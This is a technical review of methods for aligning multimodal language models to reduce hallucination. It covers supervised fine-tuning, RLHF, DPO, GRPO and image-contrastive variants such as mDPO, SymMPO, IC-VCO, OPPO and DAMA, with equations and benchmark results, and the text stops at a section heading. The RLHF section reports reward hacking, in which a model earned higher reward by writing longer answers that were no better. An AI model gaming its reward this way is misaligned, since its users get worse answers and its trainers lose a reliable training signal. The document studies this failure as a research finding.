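# Aligning multimodal language models by adapting training to the data and the model

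## Multimodal models and the standard ways of aligning them

A multimodal large language model takes images, video or sound as input alongside text, and answers in text. A user can, for example, show it a chart and ask about it. Developers first pretrain the model, which gives it general knowledge of words and pictures, and then post-train it, which shapes how it answers. Alignment is the part of post-training that brings the answers closer to what people want. For models that take images, alignment originally had the narrower aim of reducing hallucination, meaning statements in the answer that the image does not support (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025, *Aligning Multimodal LLM with Human Preference*).

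Multimodal models are usually aligned with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) or direct preference optimisation (DPO), both borrowed from work on text-only language models. Both methods learn from comparisons between two answers to the same prompt. In their standard form, they use the same settings for every comparison, whether the answers differ obviously or by a single word, and whether or not the image is needed to tell which is better. Some newer methods adapt the training to these differences, and others don't use comparisons at all.

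### From pixels to words

Most of this research uses the design of LLaVA, which Liu, Li and colleagues (2023) presented in *Visual Instruction Tuning*. An image encoder turns the image into a grid of vectors, each describing one patch of it. A connector, in LLaVA a single matrix, converts each vector to the size and format that the language model uses for words. The language model, Vicuna, receives the converted vectors in one sequence with the user's question and writes its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. In symbols, $H = W \cdot g(I)$, where $I$ is the image, $g$ the encoder, $W$ the matrix and $H$ the converted vectors, called "visual tokens".

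The encoder comes from CLIP, which *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021) introduced. CLIP has one network that encodes images and another that encodes text. Training on 400 million image-text pairs pulled the vectors of matching images and texts together and pushed those of mismatched ones apart.

Liu and colleagues trained LLaVA in two stages. They first froze the encoder and the language model and trained only the matrix, on 595,000 captioned images. Then they trained the matrix and the language model together on 158,000 examples of instructions and answers, with the encoder still frozen. Text-only GPT-4 wrote those answers from captions and object coordinates, not from the images, so some of the answers LLaVA was trained on were wrong about the image.

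*Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduced LLaVA-1.5, which replaced the matrix with a two-layer network, raised the image resolution to 336 by 336 pixels and used 558,000 examples for the first stage and 665,000 for the second. All the data is public, and the larger version trains in about a day on one eight-GPU machine, which partly explains why so many later alignment papers start from it. *Frontier Vision-Language Models* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports that the largest commercial models are now single networks pretrained on text, images and other inputs from early on, whereas the older design can leave vision as a secondary pathway, so results on LLaVA-1.5 may not carry over to these models.

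### Why the text can part from the image

The language model inside LLaVA was trained on a large amount of text before it received any visual tokens, which left it with strong expectations. *Aligning Large Multimodal Models with Factually Augmented RLHF* (Sun, Shen et al., 2023) gives a simple example, in which the model is shown a photograph of a parked motorcycle with nobody on it and asked for the gender of the rider. LLaVA answered that the rider was a woman, and a version with better fine-tuning data said the rider was a man.

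Vankadaru and DuTell (2026), in *Believing Is Seeing*, measured how often this happens when image and expectation conflict. One picture shows an eagle on a pirate's shoulder instead of the expected parrot. They counted a picture only if the model gave the expected answer without an image. Across eleven open models, the answer the image supports prevailed in 64% to 82% of these conflicts, with LLaVA-1.5 at 73%. Neither sharpening the unexpected object nor cropping the picture to it helped. Amplifying the internal components that carry the image's evidence recovered at most a third of the lost cases. They conclude that a correction has to act on the model's internal pathway for reading images. They did not try training as the correction, but it is an obvious candidate.

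The wording of a question also affects how well models answer it. In *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?*, Singla, Garg and colleagues (2026) asked eleven models four versions of a question about each of 540 images, and all eleven did worse on the hardest version.

*NoLan* (Ren, Yu and colleagues, 2026) attributes hallucinations to the language model rather than the vision encoder. It compares LLaVA-1.5's next-token probabilities with those its language model gives from the text alone, using Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution departs from another. The divergence was 1.20 where LLaVA-1.5 answered correctly and 0.46 where it hallucinated, which suggests that the image had little effect on the probabilities when the model hallucinated.

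In their other test, they took yes/no questions LLaVA-1.5 had got wrong about whether an object was present, and found that its CLIP encoder alone could answer 83% of them correctly. But the precision and recall they report (83.7% and 98.3%) imply that the object was present in about 82% of these cases, so answering "yes" every time would have scored almost as well.

### Supervised fine-tuning

One example pairs the photograph of the parked motorcycle with the prompt "Describe this photograph" and two captions. Caption A is "A motorcycle is parked at the kerb with nobody on it." Caption B is "A man is riding a motorcycle down the street." Both are fluent, and B is probably the more typical sentence about motorcycles.

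Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) uses only A, and trains the model to imitate it:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid I, x, y_{<t})$$

Here $I$ is the image, $x$ the prompt, $y_t$ the token at position $t$ of caption A, $y_{<t}$ the tokens before it and $T$ the caption's length. The model $\pi_\theta$ has adjustable parameters $\theta$, and the expression after the logarithm is the probability it gives to the correct next token. The loss falls as those probabilities rise. The loss weights every token equally, although "a" and "is" are easy to predict from the text alone and only a few words, such as "parked" and "nobody", depend on the image.

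Sun and colleagues argue that imitation can teach a model to hallucinate, because the person or program that wrote the answer did not know what the model could make out in the image. If the encoder misses a detail, training still pushes the model to assert it confidently. SFT also never shows the model a wrong answer marked as wrong. When they filtered 30% to 70% of LLaVA's fine-tuning data with a reward model and trained on the result, hallucination scores barely changed. They give the lack of negative feedback and the weakness of their filter as possible reasons.

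### RLHF

RLHF brings in caption B. People look at the photograph and both captions and mark A as the better one, which makes a preference pair: one image and prompt with a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$. A second network, the reward model $r_\phi$ (with its own parameters $\phi$), then learns to give each answer a score that reproduces these choices. The link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry model:

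$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid I, x) = \sigma\big(r_\phi(I,x,y_w) - r_\phi(I,x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The left side is the probability that a person prefers $y_w$ to $y_l$, and it depends only on the difference between their two scores. If the reward model gives A a score of 2.0 and B a score of 0.5, the predicted probability that a person prefers A is $\sigma(1.5)$, or about 82%. Training minimises $-\log P$, averaged over all pairs in the dataset.

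Next the multimodal model writes its own captions, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning adjusts the multimodal model to raise the score:

$$\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[r_\phi(I,x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big[\pi_\theta(y \mid I,x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid I,x)\big]$$

$\mathbb{E}$ is an average over answers that the current model generates for the images and prompts in the training set. $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model, a frozen copy of the model after SFT. The KL divergence $D_{\text{KL}}$ here measures how far training has moved the model from that copy, and $\beta$ (beta) sets how strongly that movement is penalized. In the example, captions like A earn a higher score and become more frequent, as long as the gain exceeds the penalty. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) explain in *Direct Preference Optimization* that the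 penalty is needed because the reward model is accurate only for answers similar to those it learned from, and because the model may otherwise collapse onto a few high-scoring answers.

Sun and colleagues were the first to apply this to an image-reading chat model. They paid about $3,000 for 10,000 comparisons and told annotators to choose the answer with fewer hallucinations, and to consider helpfulness only if neither answer had any. For evaluation, they built MMHal-Bench, a set of 96 open questions about images. GPT-4 compares each answer with a human-written one and rates it from 0 to 6, with higher scores being better. Two other benchmarks recur in later work. Object HalBench uses detailed image descriptions and measures the percentage of descriptions, and of object mentions, that include something absent from the image, so lower scores are better. AMBER evaluates free descriptions for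 invented objects and for how much of the picture they cover, and also measures accuracy on yes/no questions.

Plain RLHF did little to reduce hallucination. It raised the 7-billion-parameter model's score on LLaVA-Bench, a test of general answer quality, from 86.3 to 93.4, but left its score on MMHal-Bench, a test of hallucination, at 1.8. Sun and colleagues traced this to reward hacking, in which a model earns a higher reward without giving better answers. Their model had learned to write longer answers. They then gave the reward model human-written captions of each image and added penalties for wrong answers and for length. The MMHal-Bench score rose to 2.1, which is still low on a scale that runs to 6. The comparison does not separate the effect of the captions from that of the penalties.

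### DPO

DPO reaches the same objective without a reward model or reinforcement learning. Rafailov and colleagues start from a known result: for any reward $r$, the model that maximises the RLHF objective is

$$\pi^*(y \mid I,x) = \frac{1}{Z(I,x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid I,x)\, \exp\!\big(r(I,x,y)/\beta\big)$$

where $Z$ is whatever constant makes the probabilities add up to one. A large beta flattens the exponential and keeps the best model close to the reference. Solving for the reward gives $r = \beta \log(\pi^*/\pi_{\text{ref}}) + \beta \log Z$. Nobody can compute $Z$ in practice, since it sums over every possible answer. But it is the same for both captions of one photograph, so it cancels when Bradley-Terry subtracts one reward from the other. What remains is a loss that depends only on the model itself:

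$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid I,x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid I,x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid I,x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid I,x)}\right)\right]$$

The average is now over preference pairs. Each of the two terms inside $\sigma$ is one answer's implicit reward, and their difference is the reward gap.

As a made-up example, suppose the reference model gives caption A a log-probability of −20 and the more typical caption B −15. After some training, the figures are −18 and −17. With beta at 0.1, A's implicit reward is 0.2 and B's is −0.2, so the reward gap is 0.4 and the loss has fallen from 0.69 to 0.51. The model still assigns B a higher probability, because DPO measures change relative to the reference model, and training has moved the probabilities in the right direction but not far enough to reverse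 their order.

DPO's update weights each pair by $\sigma(-\text{reward gap})$, so pairs that the model already separates count for less. In this example, the weight has dropped from 0.50 to 0.40. The weight depends only on the reward gap, so a pair whose captions differ in every word and a pair that differs only in "parked" and "moving" get the same weight if their gaps are equal. Beta is also the same for both.

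### Where the answers come from and how far apart they are

Rafailov and colleagues' recipe samples both answers in a pair from the reference model, and people then label them. Because the answers come from the model, they are on-policy, meaning that the model would produce them with reasonable probability. Rafailov and colleagues acknowledge that in practice researchers would rather reuse public datasets, whose answers may come from other models or human writers. If an expert rewrote caption A as "Unattended motorcycle, kerbside, stand deployed", it would still be true, but it would be off-policy because LLaVA-1.5 would almost never write it. When the original SFT model is unavailable, they suggest first fine-tuning the reference model on the preferred answers, which narrows the mismatch between the model and the data.

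Later methods also try to measure a pair's difficulty. A pair is hard when its two answers are difficult to tell apart by the measure in use, commonly the CLIP score. CLIP encodes the image and the caption as vectors, and the score is the cosine of the angle between them, which is higher for a better match. *CLIPScore* (2021), which made this a standard measure of caption quality, multiplies the cosine by 2.5 and sets any negative value to zero. If A scores well above B for the motorcycle photograph, the pair is easy.

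However, CLIP scores fall in a narrow range. Nguyen, Wilson and Dalins (2025), in *Aligning Large Vision-Language Models by Deep Reinforcement Learning and Direct Preference Optimization*, describe a captioning system whose reward is 50 times the CLIP cosine, minus 10, with the constants chosen to give a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one. This implies that the cosines there average around 0.2, with a standard deviation of only about 0.02. *Human-Grounded Calibration for Long-Text Image-Text Congruence in Vision-Language Models* (2026) adds that scores in this narrow range miss partial mismatches in long texts. This is a problem for alignment because the training is meant to catch errors such as a single invented object in a long description.

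### GRPO

Reinforcement learning does not need a reward model if a rule can check the answer. Ask of the same photograph "Is anyone riding the motorcycle?" and a program can give 1 for "no" and 0 for "yes". This is a verifiable reward. The algorithm that most such work uses is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024) introduced in *DeepSeekMath* for mathematics problems. It is a variant of proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the standard algorithm for RLHF. PPO needs an additional network to estimate how good an answer is relative to expectation, at a cost in memory and computation that Liu, Fang and colleagues (2025) note in *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*. GRPO drops that network, samples a group of $N$ answers to one prompt and compares them with each other:

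$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_N)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_N)}$$

$r_i$ is the reward of answer $i$, and $A_i$ is its advantage, which sets how strongly training raises or lowers that answer's probability. If one of four answers is correct, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so the correct answer gets an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If all four are correct or all four are wrong, every numerator is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that dividing by the standard deviation also enlarges the advantages on questions that the model gets nearly always right or nearly always wrong. A correct answer gets an advantage of 2.6 when it is the only one among eight, compared with 1.0 when half are correct.

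### Two senses of "beyond preference-based training"

Some methods keep the preference pairs and change how training uses them. mDPO adds comparisons between images, so that the preferred answer has to depend on the image. DAMA adjusts beta to the pair's difficulty and the model's current responses. DA-DPO weights pairs by difficulty, as *A Survey on Post-Training of Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) describes. OPA-DPO has GPT-4V correct the model's own answers, then fine-tunes the model on the corrections before DPO begins, so that the corrections become on-policy. RLAIF-V also builds its pairs from the model's own answers, but uses an open model instead of human judges. All five methods still learn from which of two answers is better, but they don't treat preferences uniformly.

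Other methods do not use preference pairs. OmniAlign-V returns to imitation, using a dataset with more varied images, harder questions and fuller answers. Vision-R1 trains a model to locate objects and uses a rule to compute the reward from the boxes the model draws (an unrelated reasoning model has the same name). The choice of algorithm does not determine whether a method needs preference pairs. GRPO needs them if its reward model is fitted to human comparisons, but not if its reward is rule-based.

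## Making the image count in preference training

DPO on image-question pairs should teach a model which answer is better given the image. In *MDPO*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) tested whether the image contributes anything to that training. They trained one copy of Bunny-v1.0-3B, a small open model, with ordinary DPO on 10,000 preference pairs from the public Silkie dataset, and another copy on the same pairs with every image removed. The two copies scored about the same on MMHal-Bench, with the one trained without images slightly ahead.

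So Bunny could have learned whatever DPO taught it from these pairs using the text alone. The DPO loss allows this because, although the image appears in every term, it is the same for both answers in a pair. Suppose training makes sentences like caption A more probable and sentences like caption B less probable, by the same factor for every photograph. The reward gap widens and the loss falls, just as they would if the model had learned to check whether anyone was on the motorcycle. Silkie's answers come from 12 models, so the two answers in a pair probably differ in style and general quality as well as accuracy, and the model can learn to prefer a style or level of quality without using the image. Wang and colleagues call a preference learned this way an unconditional preference.

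The experiment covers one model and one dataset, and DPO had little effect there in either form. Bunny scored 2.11 before training and 2.28 after ordinary DPO. But similar evidence comes from models without preference training. In *Symmetrical Visual Contrastive Optimization*, Wu, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured how well a model predicts a caption given the matching image, an image that contradicts the caption, or no image. Across 1,000 examples, the model predicted captions best with no image and worst with the matching one.

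### mDPO's two added losses

mDPO keeps the ordinary DPO loss and adds two more. One of them holds the answer fixed and changes the image:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{image}} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid I,x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid I,x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid I',x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid I',x)}\right)$$

$I$ is the original image and $I'$ a damaged version, by default a random crop of less than 20% of the original. The preferred answer $y_w$ is the same in both terms, so a preference for certain kinds of sentence cancels out. The loss falls only if the answer gains more probability under the full photograph than under the crop. (OPA-DPO later used a similar image comparison, and some reinforcement learning methods measure the image's influence token by token.)

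The other addition deals with a side effect of DPO. Because DPO rewards only the difference between two answers, the preferred answer can become less likely during training as long as the rejected one falls faster. Take the earlier example, where the reference model gives caption A a log-probability of −20 and caption B −15. If training moves them to −22 and −20, with beta at 0.1, the implicit rewards are −0.2 and −0.5. The reward gap is 0.3 and the DPO loss has fallen from 0.69 to 0.55, although the model is now less likely to write the correct caption. Wang and colleagues observed such declines often, and added an anchor:

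$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{anchor}} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid I,x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid I,x)} - \delta\right)$$

With $\delta$ at its default of zero, this loss rises from 0.69 to 0.80 in the example, and minimizing it pushes the probability of caption A back up. mDPO adds the three losses with equal weight.

| Model and training | MMHal-Bench score (0–6) | Object HalBench, descriptions with a hallucination (%) | AMBER, descriptions with a hallucination (%) | AMBER, objects covered (%) |
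|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bunny-3B, untrained | 2.11 | 43.0 | 64.9 | 75.6 |
| Bunny-3B, DPO | 2.28 | 44.3 | 58.9 | 74.1 |
| Bunny-3B, mDPO | 2.96 | 27.0 | 37.7 | 67.4 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, untrained | 2.19 | 54.7 | 34.7 | 51.8 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, DPO | 2.14 | 49.0 | 34.5 | 55.1 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, mDPO | 2.39 | 35.7 | 24.5 | 52.4 |

"Untrained" here means before preference training. Both models hallucinated less, but Bunny also mentioned fewer of the objects in each picture, so part of its improvement may come from describing less. About half of mDPO's advantage over DPO for Bunny on MMHal-Bench comes from one of the benchmark's eight categories, questions with a false premise about the image, where the score rose from 1.50 to 4.17. On questions about attributes, the score fell from 3.25 to 3.08. Domain experts compared the two versions' answers and rated mDPO's as better or equal on 89% of the questions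 and DPO's as better on 11%.

The two additions work much better together than apart. The anchor alone raised Bunny's MMHal-Bench score by 0.08 over DPO, and the image comparison alone raised it by 0.22. Together they raised it by 0.68. One possible reason is that the image comparison also depends only on a difference, so without an anchor the model can satisfy it by making the preferred answer less likely under both images.

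### How much depends on the pairs

mDPO's lead over DPO has not held up on every dataset. Wu and colleagues built a set of about 11,000 image pairs that differ in one detail, such as the number of objects or their colour, with a matching answer for each image. Trained on ordinary preference data, LLaVA-1.5 improved over its starting point by an average of 0.8% with DPO and 2.3% with mDPO. On the new pairs the order reversed, with 7.5% for DPO and 1.4% for mDPO. On a second model the two methods tied at 4.7%.

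In *Importance Sampling for Multi-Negative Multimodal Direct Preference Optimization*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) found a larger reversal with RLHF-V, a dataset in which people corrected the hallucinated parts of model answers. DPO improved LLaVA-1.5 by an average of 21%, and mDPO improved it by 0.2%. They ran mDPO with its published settings, including a lower beta than they used for their own method, so the settings may explain some of the difference.

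DPO plausibly neglects the image when the text alone shows which answer is better. If two answers differ only in a visible fact, such as "parked" versus "moving", the text offers few clues and ordinary DPO has to use the image. Better pairs can then achieve much of what mDPO's image comparison is meant to achieve.

Wu and colleagues' loss, S-VCO, produced larger gains from the same data. It trains the model to favour an answer more with the matching image than with no image, and more with no image than with an image that contradicts the answer. Each image in a pair serves in turn as the matching one, so the model can't succeed by learning to reject images that look edited. S-VCO improved LLaVA-1.5 by 12.2% on average and the second model by 8.6%. Training the second model only to imitate the same answers made it 2.0% worse, so the comparison between images matters as well as the data.

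### The term that does not cancel

There is also a mathematical objection to comparing images in this way. Liu, Song and colleagues (2025) first raised it in *Mitigating Hallucination Through Theory-Consistent Symmetric Multimodal Preference Optimization*, and Deng, Zou and colleagues (2026) developed a different remedy in *Learning from Fine-Grained Visual Discrepancies*.

In DPO's derivation, the normalising term $\beta \log Z(I,x)$ cancels only because the two answers share an image. When one answer appears with two images, subtracting the rewards gives

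$$r(I,x,y_w) - r(I',x,y_w) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid I,x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid I,x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid I',x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid I',x)} + \beta \log \frac{Z(I,x)}{Z(I',x)}$$

The last term remains because $Z$ depends on the reference model's probabilities for all possible answers and on the rewards of those answers, both of which differ between a full photograph and a crop. mDPO omits this term, which amounts to assuming that $Z$ is the same for both images.

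If $u$ is the part that mDPO keeps and $c$ is the term it leaves out, mDPO weights each pair's training update by $\sigma(-u)$, whereas the full expression gives $\sigma(-u-c)$. When $u$ is 0.4, mDPO's weight is 0.40, but the full weight would be 0.20 if $c$ were 1 and 0.65 if $c$ were −1. If $c$ stays fixed during training, as Liu and colleagues assume, leaving it out never reverses the direction of a pair's update, but it gives some pairs too much influence and others too little. mDPO's loss can still be useful, but DPO's proof that the best solution to its loss is also the best solution to the RLHF objective does not apply to mDPO.

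Liu and colleagues' remedy, SymMPO, pairs each image with the most similar other image in the dataset and produces a correct answer for both. For each image, the model then learns to prefer that image's answer to the other image's answer. Each comparison has only one image, so $Z$ cancels. A further loss keeps the two reward gaps similar in size.

Liu and colleagues trained LLaVA-1.5-7B with DPO, mDPO and SymMPO on the same 21,400 image-prompt pairs. SymMPO did best on MMHal-Bench, scoring 2.89 against 2.71 for mDPO and 2.44 for DPO. But ordinary DPO did best on Object HalBench, with hallucinations in 12.9% of descriptions, against 19.9% for mDPO and 19.5% for SymMPO. Liu and colleagues suspect this result comes from their training answers, which they checked against machine-written captions that missed fine detail.

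### Both images in one context

Deng and colleagues' method, IC-VCO, gives the model both images at once, in random order. The prompt ends with an instruction to respond based on either the first or the second image. For example, the model might see the original photograph of the parked motorcycle and a version with a rider. It should prefer "nobody on it" to "a man riding it" when told to use the original, and the reverse when told to use the other image. Both answers in each comparison share the same images and instruction, so $Z$ cancels, and the model can still compare the pictures directly.

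People usually show a model one image at a time, so IC-VCO also runs ordinary DPO on single images. A further loss pulls the single-image preference towards the two-image one, so that what the model learns from comparing two images carries over. This loss applies only when the two-image version ranks the answers correctly and is more confident than the single-image version. IC-VCO includes anchors in both settings.

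Deng and colleagues also changed the images. An image-editing model altered one detail of each original, and a second model checked the result, which produced 19,453 usable examples. Averaged over five benchmarks, LLaVA-NeXT-Interleave scored 59.1 before training. With the edited images it scored 60.4 after DPO, 62.0 after mDPO, 62.1 after SymMPO (without its ordinary DPO term) and 63.4 after IC-VCO. On LLaVA-OneVision, IC-VCO's lead over the best alternative was only 0.5 points. With IC-VCO, LLaVA-NeXT-Interleave's AMBER score on questions about relations between objects fell from 74.5 to 70.5, and only 828 of the edits changed a relation.

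It is hard to tell how much of the gain comes from removing the leftover term. Nobody can compute the term directly, so Deng and colleagues compared training set-ups with and without the mismatch. With single images, training that compared one answer across two images scored lower than training that compared two answers under one image, by 2.0 points when the altered images were synthetic and by 0.6 points when they were edited. But these set-ups also differ in what the model has to compare. In a closer test, they kept both images in the context and compared the same answer under the two instructions. This brought the mismatch back, and performance fell again, though by less than before.

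The anchor seems to matter more. Removing it from IC-VCO lowered its score by 2.2 points, putting it behind mDPO, while removing any other single component lowered the score by at most 0.7. The objection is mathematically sound, but a large part of IC-VCO's advantage depends on a component that mDPO already had.

### Ordered images and several rejected images

mDPO compares an image only with a worse one. OPPO, which Zou, Deng and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Clearer Sight, Fewer Lies*, adds a better one. It starts from the observation that models often attend to the right part of an image and still answer wrongly. One model focused on a bus's number, 727, and read it as 720. When Zou and colleagues enlarged the regions that LLaVA-1.5 attended to, without any training, its accuracy on TextVQA, a test of reading text in images, rose from 49.3% to 58.1%.

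OPPO builds this into training with three versions of each image. The stronger version $I^+$ stretches the regions that the model attends to for the given question and compresses the rest. The original $I$ comes next, and the weaker version $I^-$ has noise added. Writing $\ell(I)$ for $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ of the preferred answer under image $I$, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ordered}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta_1[\ell(I^+) - \ell(I)]\big) - \log \sigma\big(\beta_2[\ell(I) - \ell(I^-)]\big)$$

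so the same correct answer should gain probability as the evidence for it gets clearer. OPPO adds this to ordinary DPO, along with losses that concentrate on the words where the two answers differ and limit drift at each token. Both comparisons are between different images, so each has its own leftover $Z$ term.

After OPPO training on 8,000 examples, LLaVA-1.5 hallucinated in 14.9% of AMBER descriptions, compared with 24.5% after mDPO, and it covered more objects (59.3% against 52.4%). Zou and colleagues say they re-evaluated every baseline, but seven of their figures for mDPO are identical to those that Wang and colleagues published for a model trained on different data, so the comparison is weaker than it looks. The differences in hallucination rate are smaller on newer models. OPPO reached 26.4% against 28.6% for mDPO on LLaVA-NeXT, and 19.2% against 20.8% on Qwen2.5-VL, down from 21.1%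 before training. Accuracy on KIE-HVQA, a test of reading degraded documents, fell from 43.5% to 31.6% with OPPO, and further with DPO and mDPO.

Training works better when it enlarges the relevant regions of the image. LLaVA-NeXT hallucinated in 4.3% of Object HalBench descriptions when trained with the loss on ordered images, and in 9.0% without it. When Zou and colleagues shifted the attention maps at random, so that training enlarged irrelevant regions, the rate was 7.5%.

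Li and colleagues instead use several rejected images for each answer. A single altered image can differ from the original in only a few ways, and a model that learns to reject a green apple may still accept a pear. Their method, MISP-DPO, replaces Bradley-Terry with the Plackett-Luce model, which gives the probability that one option beats a whole set:

$$P = \frac{\exp r(I)}{\exp r(I) + \sum_{i=1}^{N} \exp r(I'_i)}$$

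Here $r(I)$ is the implicit reward of the preferred answer under the original image, and $r(I'_i)$ is its reward under rejected image $i$. With one rejected image, this is the same as mDPO's comparison. With three, the update gives the most weight to the rejected image under which the answer has the highest reward. The leftover term also appears here, once for each rejected image.

Li and colleagues choose the three images by using CLIP to represent how each candidate differs from the original in relation to the prompt. A sparse autoencoder, a network that describes its input with a few active features, breaks this difference into components. The method favours candidates with large or unusual differences, then picks ones that differ from each other.

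The choice of images mattered more than their number. On LLaVA-1.5, three random images improved scores by an average of 22%, barely above DPO's 21%, while the selected images improved them by 30%. On two Qwen2.5-VL models, random images did worse than DPO, and the selected ones did better (5.4% against 3.9% on the larger model, 19.9% against 13.1% on the smaller). Because these figures average percentage changes, they give a lot of weight to scores that started low, such as one HallusionBench accuracy score that rose from 12.3% to 24.8% on LLaVA-1.5. Using five images instead of three didn't help further and lowered HallusionBench scores.

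### Which altered image teaches most

A random image from elsewhere is a poor choice. In Wang and colleagues' tests on Bunny, it left hallucinations in 40.7% of Object HalBench descriptions, compared with 27.0% for the small crop and 33.7% for a crop of 20% to 50%. A model can tell a kitchen from a street without checking whether anyone is on the motorcycle. But an image that is too similar may still fit the answer, which would make the preference label wrong.

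Experiments with noise show that an image can be corrupted too little or too much. *CHiP* (2025), which adds noise to the image in small steps, got its best results at 500 steps, and *MCM-DPO* (2025), which trains models to write image descriptions for blind users, got its best at 700. Both report worse results with less noise, and *MCM-DPO* also reports worse results with more. Zou and colleagues also found that noise worked better than blurring the image or blacking out the relevant region, since the model can only guess when the evidence is completely hidden.

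Crops give less consistent results. They worked best in Wang and colleagues' tests, but Liu and colleagues got better results from noisy, synthetic or similar images than from cropped or black ones. This is not surprising, because a random crop doesn't depend on the question. Caption A is still true if a crop of the motorcycle photograph keeps the empty seat, but a crop that keeps only the road supports neither caption.

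Similarity alone is not enough either. Li and colleagues got worse results on both Qwen models with three images retrieved for similarity than with images chosen by their own method. Wu and colleagues kept only pairs of images whose embeddings were similar in a CLIP-type encoder, which captures overall meaning, but different in DINOv2, a vision-only encoder that is better at detail. Filtering the pairs and rewriting their captions raised S-VCO's average improvement from 6.8% to 8.6%.

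The most promising alteration is therefore a realistic edit that changes only the fact in question, such as adding a rider to the motorcycle. Deng and colleagues' edited images had a mean CLIP similarity to the originals of 94.7 out of 100, against 72.9 for synthetic ones, and replacing synthetic examples with edited ones improved all six methods they tested on both models. But the images don't account for all of the improvement. Ordinary DPO, which never compares images, also gained 1.1 points on LLaVA-OneVision, presumably because each edited image came with a new answer that differed from the original answer only in the edited detail.

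## Adjusting training to the pair and to the model: DAMA

Pairs whose answers differ in a single detail reward a model for using the image, but ordinary DPO makes little progress on them. *DAMA* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tracked the gap in reward between preferred and rejected answers during DPO training of a multimodal model. The gap kept widening on easy pairs, where the preferred answer had a much higher CLIP score than the rejected one, but stayed small on hard pairs, where the two scores were close. *DA-DPO* (2026) also reports that models overemphasise easy pairs.

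DAMA keeps the preference pairs and the DPO loss but changes beta. It raises beta for easy pairs and for batches that the model already separates well, and lowers it for hard pairs and for batches that the model separates badly. An earlier version of the paper, *DAMO* (2025), calls the method DAMO. Each half of DAMA can also run alone, and Lu and colleagues call the model-aware half MDPO, which is unrelated to mDPO. Another option is to weight each pair's loss according to a reward signal, as *MM-RLHF* (Zhang and colleagues, 2025) does.

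### β-DPO, the text-only forerunner

Three of DAMA's authors had already worked on changing beta for text-only models. In *β-DPO*, Wu, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested whether the best beta depends on the data. They took close pairs from Anthropic's HH dataset, which has about 170,000 dialogues, each with a preferred and a rejected answer. To make wide pairs, they kept the preferred answers and replaced the rejected ones with answers from a small model, Pythia-2.8B. They trained models on each set with several betas and used GPT-4 to judge how often a trained model's answer beat the dataset's preferred one.

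On the close pairs, raising beta from 0.1 to 0.5 lowered Pythia-1.4B's win rate from 42% to 33%. On the wide pairs, a higher beta tended to help. Wu and colleagues concluded that close pairs are informative and should be trained with a low beta, which they associate with aggressive updates, while wide pairs should be trained with a high beta and cautious updates. But the two answers in a wide pair also come from different sources, so a model could tell them apart by style. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of the size of the difference between answers from the effect of style.

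β-DPO sets beta once for each batch:

$$\beta_{\text{batch}} = \big[1 + a\,(\bar{M} - M_0)\big]\,\beta_0$$

Here $\beta_0$ is the base value, usually 0.1, and $\bar{M}$ is the average reward gap in the batch. $M_0$ is a running mean, which moves a tenth of the way towards each new batch's average. The constant $a$ controls how strongly beta responds, and values from 0.6 to 1.0 usually worked best. For example, if $a$ is 0.6, $M_0$ is 1.0 and the batch average is 1.5, beta rises from 0.1 to 0.13.

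β-DPO also discards 20% of each batch. It draws the remaining pairs at random, and a pair's chance is highest when its reward gap is close to $M_0$, as *Margin Adaptive DPO* (2025) explains in its summary of the method. Wu and colleagues reason that the model has little left to learn from a pair with a very large gap, and that a pair with a very negative gap may have the wrong label.

Pythia-2.8B won 51.5% of comparisons after DPO and 57.1% after β-DPO. Changing beta alone gave 55.2%, and filtering alone gave 53.4%. On the smaller Pythia-410M, filtering helped more than changing beta.

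When Wu and colleagues applied the same rule to each pair separately, the model did worse than with a fixed beta, which casts some doubt on DAMA's approach. On a mixture of 40% wide and 60% close pairs, the win rate was 29.2% with a fixed beta, 34.9% with a beta per batch and 16.8% with a beta per pair. They saw the same pattern when a separate reward model supplied the gaps. Llama-3-8B, trained with a DPO variant called SimPO, had a length-adjusted win rate of 53.7% with a fixed beta, 54.9% with a beta per batch and 49.1% with a beta per pair.

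Wu and colleagues blame extreme values of beta. Their formula allows beta to be negative. For example, when $a$ is 0.6, a pair whose gap is 2 below $M_0$ gets a beta of −0.02, which would train the model towards the rejected answer. Averaging over a batch makes extreme values much less likely.

### Measuring the pair with CLIP

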